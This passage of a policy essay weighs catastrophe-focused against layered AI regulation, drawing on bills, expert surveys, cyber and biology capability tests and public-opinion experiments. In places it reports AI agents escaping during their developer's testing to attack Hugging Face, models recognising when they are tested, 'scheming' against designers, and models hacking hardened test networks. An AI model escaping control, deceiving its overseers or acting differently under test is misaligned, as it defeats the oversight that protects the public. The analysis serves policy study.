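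Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a well-defended server resists rogue AI agents and human hackers alike, so the same spending protects against both. They expect organisations to test a system in minor jobs before trusting it with important ones. For example, if a robot sent to buy paperclips ignored traffic laws to get there sooner, its owner would shut it down long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. They regard deception by AI systems as an engineering problem, and think AI can help people detect it.

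The point about servers is sound for ordinary attacks, provided defences improve as fast as the agents do. The point about gradual trust is weaker after the events of 2026. It explains why a hospital would reject an unreliable agent, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face got out during the developer's own testing, before any customer could reject them. The attack shows that dangerous behaviour can begin before deployment, when use-based rules do not apply, although nobody died and it does not show that an AI system could overpower humanity.

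Narayanan and Kapoor also call catastrophic misalignment "speculative", because further research might show that the true risk is zero. They compare it to an asteroid that in early 2025 seemed to have about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth, until better measurements ruled out an impact. They use the comparison to argue for research, but it also supports some oversight of developers. Any astronomer with a good enough telescope could measure the asteroid, whereas outsiders can examine an unreleased model only if its developer agrees or the law requires it.

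A law can assign responsibility even when there is no user. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 makes a company answerable for how its car drives itself, because the person in the seat is not driving. A legislature could likewise make developers answerable for what their agents do during training and tests, and appoint inspectors who understand that work. Supporters of the sector-based approach could accept this by treating frontier AI development as a sector of its own, like nuclear power. They would have to give up the idea that rules should apply only to uses, and their statute would probably look a lot like the FRONTIER Act.

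## The case against any single organising concern

A country that kept its sector rules and added a statute for frontier developers would have a layered approach, with different parts of the law covering different harms. Its supporters consider this normal, since people don't expect electricity law to have a single purpose. Fire codes cover the wiring in a house, and different officials decide what the power company may charge. Curl and Rozenshtein complain that the press makes the policy issues harder to understand by calling bills on deepfakes, biased decisions and rogue systems all "AI legislation". If they are right, people may be looking for one organising concern partly because the bills share a label.

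### Present and future harms as a false choice

In *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Arbel, Tokson and Lin (2024) argue that people who fear extinction and people who fear biased algorithms are wrong to think they must compete for attention. A senator unconcerned about discrimination may back oversight of AI because he fears a pandemic, and his vote can also help people whom a biased algorithm would harm. A law on present harms gives later legislators something to amend when a new danger appears. Lawsuits over small failures can expose a faulty system before it does widespread damage.

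Some measures also serve both purposes. Tokson and colleagues give the example of red-teaming. Testers who check whether a model produces toxic text also learn how easily users can manipulate it and how much dangerous information it contains. But this overlap is mostly limited to general tests of a model. An auditor checking whether a hospital's triage tool underrates the needs of patients from one ethnic group, for example, needs that hospital's patient records, which are no use for assessing risks from pathogens.

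The three scholars see no reason why addressing one kind of risk should get in the way of addressing the other. That is plausible while a legislature is passing laws, because it can pass one on fraud and another on self-improving AI. Once both are in force, though, an official may be unable to advance the aims of one without setting back those of the other.

They also have doubts about relying on a separate law for each risk, because they think this might cost too much, take too long and leave gaps. Their main regime would be "systemic" regulation, meaning oversight of AI as a technology from research and design onwards, which could include government approval before release. They would add narrower laws to this. The main regime would have no single organising concern, but the agency running it would still have to decide which dangers to test for first.

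AlgorithmWatch's *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from a European research and campaign group, is more pessimistic about cooperation. The group takes long-term risks seriously but rejects artificial general intelligence as the sole focus of policy. It thinks work on present and future harms could in theory complement each other, but not once people treat extinction as categorically more important. It criticises longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate present decisions. On this view, even a 1% chance of extinction, multiplied by a practically unlimited number of future people, outweighs any harm to people alive today, including violations of their rights.

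This objection to that calculation is fair, but few of the disputed laws depend on the calculation. The FRONTIER Act's threshold is about 50 casualties, and Salib defended New York's bill mainly because it was cheap. AlgorithmWatch calls its own alternative "rights-first", so it also proposes a ranking, but a different one.

### Dividing the work between Washington and the states

Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican behind HB 286, would leave children's online safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states and have the federal government deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines.

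The argument for the federal half is fairly strong. If one state let a developer release a model that helped people make a pathogen, the epidemic would spread to other states, whose voters had no say in the risk. Winter and Bullock (2026) add in *Radical Optionality* that state governments generally can't store and use detailed information about frontier models securely. An essay in the Yale Journal on Regulation makes the constitutional argument that the founders gave the federal government its powers partly to handle national emergencies.

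The other half, leaving everyday harms to the states, needs a different justification because these harms cross borders too. A companion chatbot is the same product in Ohio as in Oregon. But people disagree about how much freedom a 15-year-old should have online, and states, which Fiefia calls "laboratories of democracy", can try different rules and learn from one another.

The line between federal and state responsibilities is hard to agree on. Fiefia would give fraud to the states, but The Regulatory Review's *A New State and Federal Compact for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) assigns cross-border crimes such as bank fraud to the federal government, along with terrorism and biological weapons. R Street Institute's *Congress has fresh chance to address AI governance* suggests that Congress could take up child safety as well as model safety. Fiefia's own state bill would have made the largest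 developers publish safety plans, a matter his division assigns to the federal government. He can answer that states are filling in until Congress acts, but then his division doesn't limit what they may do in the meantime.

A federal minimum would make the line matter less. In *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug*, Weinberg wants Congress to set one for existential safety, national security and cross-border harms, and to let states go further. Companies would then face several sets of rules on the same danger, though he thinks the cost would be trivial for the largest. Congress is still fighting over how much state law to displace, but it need not settle this in one bill. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that the division of powers over many past technologies evolved as regulators experimented and industry adapted.

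### How small harms could add up to a catastrophe

The layered approach assumes that lawmakers can tell the harms apart. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that they overlap. She describes a "decisive" path to existential catastrophe, in which a superintelligent system causes sudden ruin, and an "accumulative" path, in which many smaller disruptions weaken institutions over time until a shock causes a collapse from which civilisation can't recover. She compares the accumulative path to climate change, where each emission seems minor.

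Her main example takes place in 2040. Deepfakes have made rational public debate nearly impossible, automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and people censor themselves because they expect surveillance. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off power on three continents. A society without these problems might have survived the blackout, but in this one markets crash, disinformation hampers every attempt to restore order, governments can't coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

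If she is right, a law aimed only at the final attack overlooks much of what makes that attack fatal. The FRONTIER Act's single-incident condition would exclude most of the damage done before the attack. AlgorithmWatch describes a similar chain, in which human rights violations erode democracy, governments then fail to coordinate, and nobody can deal with existential threats. It considers this route to collapse about as plausible as one through misaligned AI.

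The evidence for either story is thin. A thought experiment shows that a path is conceivable, not that it is likely, and Kasirzadeh herself calls for simulations to test hers. Critics can point out that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains. But most countries recovered, so the pandemic is better evidence that shocks spread than that they cause permanent collapse. A long chain of events also requires every step to happen. If each of the three transitions in AlgorithmWatch's chain had a 50% chance, the whole chain would have a 12.5% chance.

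Even if the accumulative argument is sound, it doesn't show that all harms matter equally. Kasirzadeh applies it to "critically significant" social risks and accepts that some social risks have no existential implications. Mass manipulation of voters might well leave a country less able to handle a crisis, but the deaths in the triage and chatbot test cases probably would not. Patients and chatbot users deserve protection because they could die, whether or not their deaths would weaken civilisation.

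The argument therefore supports widening a catastrophe-centred law more than it supports having no organising concern. Congress could add large-scale manipulation to the FRONTIER Act's routes to catastrophe, or count some harms cumulatively. To decide which present harms to include, it would still have to rank them by how much they contribute to collapse.

The argument does not support a collection of unconnected laws either. Kasirzadeh warns that risks can build up unnoticed under separate frameworks. She proposes central oversight of advanced AI and bodies that monitor particular sectors and share what they find. Paz (2025) adds in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* that companies adapt to legal categories, for example by splitting a high-risk system into modules to avoid a threshold. A law with many separate parts gives them more boundaries to exploit.

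### A bill with a long list of harms

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Josh Hawley and the Connecticut Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced in the U.S. Senate in September 2025, appears to cover more than threats to life and national security. Its definition of an "adverse AI incident" includes loss of control, weaponisation by a foreign adversary or terrorist group, threats to critical infrastructure, and "scheming", which means deceiving the people who design or operate a system. It also includes "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets".

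The list doesn't rank these harms. If anything, it makes civil liberties harder to invoke than loss of control, because their erosion has to be "significant", whereas a system counts as out of control if it deviates at all from its operator's rules. A chatbot that answered in English after its operator told it to use French would meet that definition. The word "and" is also a problem, because a court that read it literally might require damage to liberty, competition and jobs all at once.

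The rest of the bill shows that its organising concern is dangerous capability. Its threshold of 10^26 operations would probably exclude both the triage tool and a résumé filter. The Department of Energy, which oversees America's nuclear weapons laboratories, would run the tests. The department would use the methods of skilled attackers, recommend ways to contain dangerous models and draw up options for managing superintelligence, including nationalisation. None of the programme's eight listed activities mentions civil liberties by name, although the department's plan for Congress must assess them. A developer that refused to take part would pay at least $1 million a day, but the bill offers no compensation to someone whose liberties had suffered.

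A laboratory can test whether a model gives useful advice on nerve agents, but it can't easily test whether the model will erode civil liberties, because that depends on whether a police force uses it to find stolen cars or to follow protesters. The department's plan would also have to propose continuous monitoring of AI hardware and cloud computing, which might worry civil libertarians.

Hawley and Blumenthal could say they have left the ranking to a later Congress. Their programme would gather evidence and expire after seven years unless Congress renewed it. A developer that cooperated with the department could release a model even if the model did badly in every test. But whoever chooses the tests influences which harms Congress will have evidence about. The bill has not become law, and Winter and Bullock wrote in April 2026 that it had no serious chance of passing.

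### Three conflicts

Even a carefully layered law needs rules for cases where two of its aims conflict, and each of those rules in effect ranks one aim above the other, at least for that case.

| Conflict | Possible rule | Ranking it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Public disclosure against security secrecy | Publish unless officials show a specific danger | Accountability first, with exceptions |
| | Keep test results classified | Security first |
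| | Publish after 90 days | Security first for a limited time |
| Monitoring for weapons misuse against privacy | Scan and store every conversation | Preventing mass death first |
| | Scan everything, keep only what looks dangerous | Prevention weighs more, but privacy limits the means |
| | Search only with a warrant | Privacy first |
| A fixed number of inspectors | Send them where they prevent the most expected deaths | Lives count equally, and harms other than death count for nothing |
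| | Follow complaints | Harms with identifiable victims first |
| | Give each harm an equal share | No harm outranks another, whatever its size |

Winter and Bullock would handle disclosure much as the FRONTIER Act does, with a public version of the information and the sensitive details reserved for a federal agency. This removes much of the conflict, but some results are useful to both the public and attackers. Suppose a test shows that a simple trick gets a model to explain how to sabotage a water plant. Publishing the result would warn customers and push the developer to fix the fault, but it would also teach attackers the trick. A 90-day delay works if the developer can fix the model in that time, but not if the model's weights are already public.

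Under Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, the department would run classified tests and give its report to the developer. If the tests also revealed that the model gave worse legal advice to people with foreign names, the bill would not require anyone to tell those people. A state official investigating harm to children would also have to work from whatever the company had published.

The privacy conflict depends heavily on numbers. Suppose a service has 100 million users, of whom 100 are trying to make a biological weapon. A scanner that catches 99% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else would flag 99 dangerous people and about 100,000 innocent ones. Someone would have to read the conversations of roughly 1,000 harmless people for each dangerous one. Many people would accept that to stop a pandemic, but far fewer would to catch someone buying stolen credit cards. Even a regulator who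 cared only about catastrophe would have a reason to limit the scanning, since Kasirzadeh counts surveillance among the harms that could build up to one.

Laws on everyday harms can also conflict with one another. Keith reports that Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, complained that some online safety rules require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data they may collect or keep. Reason quotes a warning from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, that age checks could link every chatbot conversation to a verified identity. This would also help police trace someone researching a weapon. A child-safety law could therefore make weapons monitoring more intrusive without legislators having debated that effect.

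The hardest of these problems is deciding where to send inspectors. Suppose an agency can hire ten more. If it sent them to hospitals, they would prevent 80 deaths a year from faulty triage tools. If it sent them to frontier developers, they would cut the yearly chance of a disaster that kills a million people from 0.1% to 0.09%, which would save 100 lives a year on average. An agency that compared expected deaths would therefore send them to the developers. But nobody can estimate the chance of disaster so precisely, and if the true reduction were half as large, the same comparison would send them to hospitals. An official who distrusted such estimates might assign inspectors according to complaints instead, but would then do little about a disaster that had not yet happened.

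A legislature can spare officials this choice by giving each agency its own staff. Specialisation also limits the conflict, because a weapons chemist would be little help in checking a hospital's records. But someone still has to divide the money. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill provides no new funding, as Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) points out, so the Energy Department would probably have to take staff from other work. Congress would then be putting AI testing ahead of that work without saying so.

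### Whether broad mandates dilute effort

Critics of broad mandates argue that an agency told to prevent every AI harm may prevent none well. Its managers can defend almost any use of their time, and they will be tempted by tasks that are easy to count, such as checking that chatbots carry the right labels. Until 2010, the US Minerals Management Service both collected royalties from offshore oil companies and policed their safety. After the Deepwater Horizon explosion killed 11 workers, the government divided those jobs among separate bodies. The agency had a financial reason to regulate drilling leniently, which an AI safety agency need not have, but the case shows that one duty can weaken another inside the same agency.

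Defenders of the layered approach can reply that they want several agencies with narrow mandates, not one with a broad mandate. Weinberg adds that independent bodies will cover areas that a single regulator never would. Dividing the work this way answers the worry about confused managers, but it spreads scarce experts more thinly. Five agencies might each have two competent people, when one agency could have had ten who checked each other's work.

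As a compromise, one technical body could test models for all the agencies, and each agency would decide separately what to do about the results. The statute could set the body's priorities. For example, it might require the body to test, before a model's release, whether the model can help with weapons, and to answer other agencies' requests within 60 days. The body would then put the risk of mass death first in its testing, but preventing it would not become the purpose of all AI law.

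## How likely and how large the catastrophic harms are

A testing body that put mass death first would need some idea of how likely mass death is. An insurer estimates the chance of a house fire from past fires, but there are no past AI catastrophes to count, so lawmakers have to rely on expert opinion, tests of what models can do, and a short record of accidents.

### What 272 experts expected

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts in 37 countries about 24 risks, from biased decisions to AI-designed weapons. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their answers. The survey ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the experts completed all three.

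Experts needed two years of relevant work or three substantial publications on AI risk to take part. The researchers invited 826 people found through their own database and colleagues' recommendations, and 163 of them took part. The other participants came through professional networks or a public self-nomination form.

Experts rated only the risks they knew about. For each one, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was by September 2030. A catastrophe meant more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable harm of another kind, such as the global collapse of democracy. The experts rated each risk under two scenarios, one in which companies and governments added no new precautions against AI risks and one in which they added pragmatic, cost-effective ones.

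Without new precautions, the average chance of catastrophe was above 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With new precautions, the average was still above 10% for five risks, including environmental harm and inequality, and at least 5% for all 24.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, no new precautions | With pragmatic precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or self-copying | 21.5% | 12% |
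| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI acting against human goals | About 17% | 9% |
| Competitive races between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 5–10% |

These figures can't be added to give an overall chance of catastrophe, because the categories overlap and one disaster could lead to another. An AI-designed pathogen, for example, would fit both of the top two categories.

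### How far to trust the percentages

People who think the dangers of AI are exaggerated seldom spend years studying them and are less likely to volunteer for a long survey about them. Each expert also rated their own speciality, which may be the subject that worries them most. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge both possible sources of bias. They add that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting near-term events.

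The published figures are averages, so a worried minority can raise them considerably. If eight out of ten experts put a risk at 5% and the other two put it at 85%, the average is 21%, even though most of them think catastrophe is unlikely. The study's experts disagreed sharply about how likely the worst outcomes were.

The answer format may also have raised the figures. People tend to spread points too evenly when they divide them among several boxes, and a respondent with no idea would put 20 of 100 points in each of five boxes. The highest average for catastrophe was 21.5%, close to the 20% that such a respondent would give. Respondents gave even exposure to toxic content, such as hate speech, at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe after precautions, which is hard to believe if a catastrophe is on the scale of a million deaths.

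But an expert could predict a catastrophe without expecting anyone to die, because losses of $100 billion would meet the study's financial threshold. American agencies typically value preventing one death at about $13 million, so a million deaths would be valued at $13 trillion, or 130 times that threshold. One participant thought it would be extremely difficult to keep the cost of biased AI below $20 billion a year, or $100 billion over the five years. Saeri and colleagues first set the threshold at $10 billion, but raised it because some of the harms already cost more than that each year.

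This study and the FRONTIER Act define catastrophe differently, so a 10% chance in the study doesn't mean a 10% chance of a catastrophe under the bill. The bill's thresholds are far lower, but all the harm must come from a single incident, whereas the study's experts could count losses that built up gradually.

The comparisons between risks are probably more reliable than the percentages, because most of these biases raise every figure. These comparisons only partly support a law centred on mass death. Weapons and cyberattacks rank near the top, but so does the concentration of power, which is not among the bill's routes to catastrophe. When the experts each picked the three risks that most concerned them, the category of weapons and cyberattacks was chosen most often, but by only 27% of them.

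### Less worried forecasters

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is more cautious. Over 100 experts contributed, including Sayash Kapoor, who regards AI as a normal technology, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers. The report's summary gives no overall probability of catastrophe. It says that current systems lack the capabilities for a loss of control with no clear way back, though they are improving in relevant areas. It also says that several developers added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that their new models would help novices with biological weapons. According to ASIS International's *2026 international safety report*, some of the experts thought loss of control implausible, while others thought it likely enough to deserve attention.

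Legislators can't use that report to judge whether catastrophe matters more than everyday harm, because it leaves out bias and privacy to focus on risks from the most advanced systems. It also covers only evidence published before December 2025, which excludes Mythos and the attack on Hugging Face.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which superforecasters and specialists spent months trying to change one another's minds, produced much lower estimates. The median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI specialist put it at 3%. Saeri and colleagues cite tournament forecasts of 0.01% to 0.35% for an AI catastrophe that kills about 800 million people by 2030. The Delphi figures are for a million deaths or $100 billion, so the two sets of forecasts don't directly contradict each other.

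The superforecasters' record on AI is mixed. Their median forecast was that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and it did so in 2025. They could still be right that the danger is low, but that forecast is somewhat less convincing if they assumed that powerful systems were far off.

### Tests of hacking ability

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models can attack simulated company networks. In April 2026 Claude Mythos became the first model to complete one of these attacks, which has 32 steps and would take a human about 20 hours. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, and Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* notes that nobody was defending the network. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that a newer version of Mythos succeeded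 in 6 of 10. In February AISI had estimated that the length of hacking task a model could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos and another new model then exceeded that trend.

AISI next spent five months building Zero Energy, a network with stronger security and no planted way in. On 1 December it reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken in on every completed run. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives GPT-6.2 Astra's median time and cost as 15.4 hours and $168. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

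The test was still easier in some ways than a real attack. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the testers had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. No security team was watching, one Windows security feature was off, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre as saying that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But he also noted that the test network may be more secure than many real ones. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI regards the result as a minimum estimate of what the models can do.

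Safeguards may not keep these abilities out of reach for long. AISI has found that the best openly published models are four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking. If that gap holds, people could download a model with similar abilities in the first half of 2027 and remove any safeguards it has.

Better hacking tools seem much more likely to cause a billion-dollar loss than 50 deaths. In 2024, a ransomware attack on a company that runs blood tests for London hospitals forced the hospitals to postpone more than 10,000 appointments, and they have confirmed that it contributed to one death. A 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover cost the British economy an estimated £1.9 billion, although much of the company's loss came from lost production, which may not count under the FRONTIER Act.

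### Tests of help with biology

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners do dangerous kinds of laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little experience had access to a real laboratory for eight weeks. Half, chosen at random, could use leading AI models and the internet, while the rest could use only the internet. Together, the tasks resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence, but the participants worked with a type of virus used in gene therapy.

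AI made no significant difference to the main result. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did better at growing cells (69% to 55%), but that gap could be due to chance. Models often suggested the wrong genetic sequences or chemicals. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. The trial is therefore good evidence against a tenfold improvement from the models of mid-2025, but poor evidence that they gave no help.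 Its results don't cover the models of late 2026. The participants also had an easier job than a terrorist would, because they did not have to buy materials or set up a laboratory, and the models' safety filters were off.

Studies of planning have found much larger effects. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with AI beat experts on several computer-based tests. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus. These results are consistent with the trial's if AI is better at explaining what to do than at teaching people to do the laboratory work. In that case, the greater danger may come from people who already have laboratory skills and lack only the plan. There are far fewer of them than novices, but the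 trial did not test them.

### An escape and a record of deaths

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents makes a more serious escape more plausible. But it was not a loss of control as Bengio and colleagues define it, because people regained control. Nobody knows how many such escapes to expect for each one that kills people, so the breach can't be used to estimate the probability of a deadly one. Tests that find no dangerous behaviour are also weak evidence of safety, because models now more often recognise when they are being tested, according to Bengio and colleagues.

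No publicly documented incident appears to have met the FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophe. The Jakarta Post mentions recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department, but does not report deaths or losses from any of them. An attack that met the definition could have gone unrecognised as AI-assisted, since criminals rarely disclose which tools they used. AI-assisted fraud may well cost more than $1 billion a year in total, but that total is spread across many separate incidents.

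Individual deaths linked to AI chatbots have been documented. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in 2024 after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, killed himself in 2025 after confiding in ChatGPT. Both families sued. The saved conversations are unusually good evidence of what the chatbots wrote, but they can't show whether either boy would have lived without the chatbots. Character.AI agreed to settle with Setzer's family, so no court decided that question in his case, and OpenAI denies that it caused Raine's death.

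Records on driver-assistance software are more systematic, because American carmakers have to report serious crashes that occur while it is on or soon after it is switched off. In 2024 the road safety agency linked at least 13 fatal crashes to foreseeable misuse of Tesla's Autopilot. But a report that the software was on does not show that it caused the crash.

Records are least reliable for deaths like those in the triage test case. If a patient dies after waiting too long because software underrated her symptoms, her death is usually recorded as sepsis or heart disease. Public databases of AI incidents depend heavily on news stories, so they miss most such deaths but include a large share of the unusual ones. The documented deaths are far fewer than a serious pandemic would cause, but the true number could be many times higher than the documented one.

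### What a rule can change

Suppose, using invented figures, that ordinary AI harms kill 2,000 people a year and a catastrophe would kill 1 million. If the yearly chance of catastrophe is 0.2%, the expected deaths from it are also 2,000 a year (0.002 × 1,000,000). At any higher probability, catastrophe is the larger problem.

But a legislature also needs to know how many of those deaths a law would prevent. Suppose one rule would cut the chance of catastrophe by a tenth, and another would halve the number of deaths from ordinary harms.

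| Yearly chance of catastrophe | Expected deaths from catastrophe | Lives saved by cutting that chance by a tenth | Lives saved by halving the ordinary toll |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 200 | 20 | 1,000 |
| 0.2% | 2,000 | 200 | 1,000 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 4% | 40,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 |

If the chance of catastrophe is between 0.2% and 1%, catastrophe is the larger problem, but the rule on ordinary harms saves more lives. Ordinary harms may be easier to reduce, because a regulator can see which hospitals are getting triage wrong and check whether a rule has helped. It would be hard to check whether a frontier law had reduced the chance of catastrophe from 0.2% to 0.18%.

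Costs can reverse the result again. If the catastrophe rule costs $100 million a year and the other costs $2 billion, then at a 0.2% chance the catastrophe rule saves one life per $500,000 spent, and the other saves one per $2 million. Both would be good value by the standards of American agencies, so a legislature should adopt both unless it lacks the staff or budget to do so.

The Delphi figures don't show which row of the table is right. A 21% chance over five years is about 4.6% a year, and at that rate the catastrophe rule would save far more lives. But if only a tenth of the catastrophes those experts had in mind would kill a million people, the yearly chance of such a disaster is about 0.4%, and the rule on ordinary harms would save more.

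### Extinction and unreliable small probabilities

Including extinction makes the calculation far more sensitive to small probabilities. If extinction would kill eight billion people, a yearly chance of one in 4 million gives an expected 2,000 deaths a year, equal to the hypothetical toll from ordinary harms. If we also count future people and suppose there would be 80 trillion of them, the chance needed to match that toll falls to one in 40 billion. Nobody could distinguish a chance that small from zero with a test or survey.

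Actual forecasts are much higher than that. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% by 2100 comes to roughly 0.005% a year, or about 390,000 expected deaths a year among people alive today. On these numbers, even fairly unworried forecasters should regard extinction as a far larger problem than 2,000 ordinary deaths.

A law that cut the risk by a tenth would save an expected 39,000 lives a year, but one that cut it by a thousandth would save 390, fewer than would be saved by halving the ordinary toll. Nobody has a good way to tell which of these a given law would be closer to. A badly designed law might even increase the risk, for example by driving development to less careful laboratories.

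Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. There are no similar past events to count and no tested theory from which to calculate the risk, and skill at forecasting elections may not carry over to such rare events. The philosopher Nick Bostrom illustrated a related problem with an unarmed mugger who asks for his victim's wallet and promises a fantastic reward tomorrow. Whenever the victim doubts him, he promises more. A victim who simply multiplies probabilities by stakes will hand over the wallet once the promise is large enough. Lobbyists on either side could use the risk of extinction in the same way. One could claim that pausing AI would prevent extinction, and another that a pause would make it more likely by delaying the AI that would have deflected an asteroid.

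One remedy is to ignore very small probabilities. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon suggested a limit of one in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day, a risk he would disregard. But a risk of 0.38% by 2100 is well above that limit, while the same risk expressed as 0.005% a year is below it, so the answer would depend on the period the official chose.

The unreliability of the estimates is also a poor reason to treat the risk as zero. Suppose a sceptic calculates that the chance of extinction is one in a billion, but there is a 1% chance that the argument contains a serious mistake, in which case the true figure is one in 1,000. The overall chance is then about one in 100,000, or 10,000 times the sceptic's estimate. An argument that the risk is very small therefore needs to be extremely reliable before anyone can act on it.

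Legislators can avoid some of this difficulty by asking how high the probability would have to be for a law to be worth its cost. Suppose again that a catastrophe would kill 1 million people and that preventing a death is worth $13 million. A safeguard that costs $100 million a year and cuts the risk by a tenth is worth having if the yearly chance of catastrophe is above about 0.008%. A pause that costs $500 billion a year and halves the risk is worth having only if the yearly chance is almost 8% or more. If the catastrophe would be extinction, the threshold for the same pause falls to about one in 100,000. On these invented figures, a supporter of the pause has to argue either that the chance of a million deaths is very high or that there is a small chance of extinction, which nobody can measure.

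## Whether a focus on catastrophe weakens other protections

A legislature with enough staff and money can pass laws against both catastrophes and everyday harms, but critics of the catastrophe-centred approach doubt that it will. Some say that talk of extinction draws public attention away from harms AI already causes. Others say that it changes what public bodies work on, or that laws on catastrophe come with clauses that stop states from protecting people in other ways. Each claim needs its own evidence, because voters could go on worrying about biased hiring software while Congress stopped states from regulating it.

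### Frightening headlines and public concern

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim about attention in three online experiments with 10,800 people from a paid survey panel. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans.

Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. In the first experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the second, they rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter. In the third, they gave all three ratings.

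The headlines about extinction worked as one would expect on fears of extinction. They raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Their effect on ratings of present harms was much less consistent:

| Rating of present harms | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
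| Capability (1 to 5) | +0.18 | Not reported | +0.12 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | Not reported | −0.42 | +0.11 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | Not reported | +0.36 | +0.07 |

Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so they corrected for the chance that some would look true by luck. After the correction, only the rise of 0.18 was clearly significant. The fall of 0.42, the one result that supports the critics, just missed the usual threshold for significance (an adjusted p-value of 0.051) and did not recur in the larger third experiment.

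This is good evidence that a few alarming articles don't make people stop caring about bias or misinformation. It is weaker evidence about the effects of years of such coverage, because participants read the headlines only once. A participant can also give every risk a nine, but a committee chair who has time for six hearings on AI and spends five on superintelligence has one left for everything else. Legislators also listen to lobbyists and party leaders, whom no headline experiment includes. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the experiments don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

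Some critics argue that warnings of extinction weaken other protections less directly, by making AI look powerful and so attracting investment and hype. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT's success caused both the investment and the warnings. Even if the warnings did attract money, critics would still have to show that the money made governments neglect present harms.

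### Which harms people want addressed

Participants in the experiments rated AI as more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them. In a message test with 1,063 people, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) similarly found that concern about AI rises when messages deal with jobs, relationships and mental health (*From Catastrophic to Concrete*). They work for a campaign agency and for organisations that want more public engagement with AI policy, so they were looking for messages that would mobilise people rather than measuring what people think unprompted.

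Other polls show that people want AI regulated but reveal little about which harms worry them. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites a finding by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, that 65% of Americans, and 53% of Republicans, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. Lau and colleagues report that in an exit poll for the broadcaster NBC in the November 2026 elections, AI and data centres weighed heavily on the choices of more than half of voters. A voter who feared extinction and one who feared a higher electricity bill could have given the same answer. Crowell & Moring add that voters passed more than 40 local and state measures restricting data centres, so many people were evidently concerned about electricity bills.

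None of this looks like a public that has forgotten everyday harms. If legislators neglect them, they are probably not following public opinion.

### The institutes that dropped "safety"

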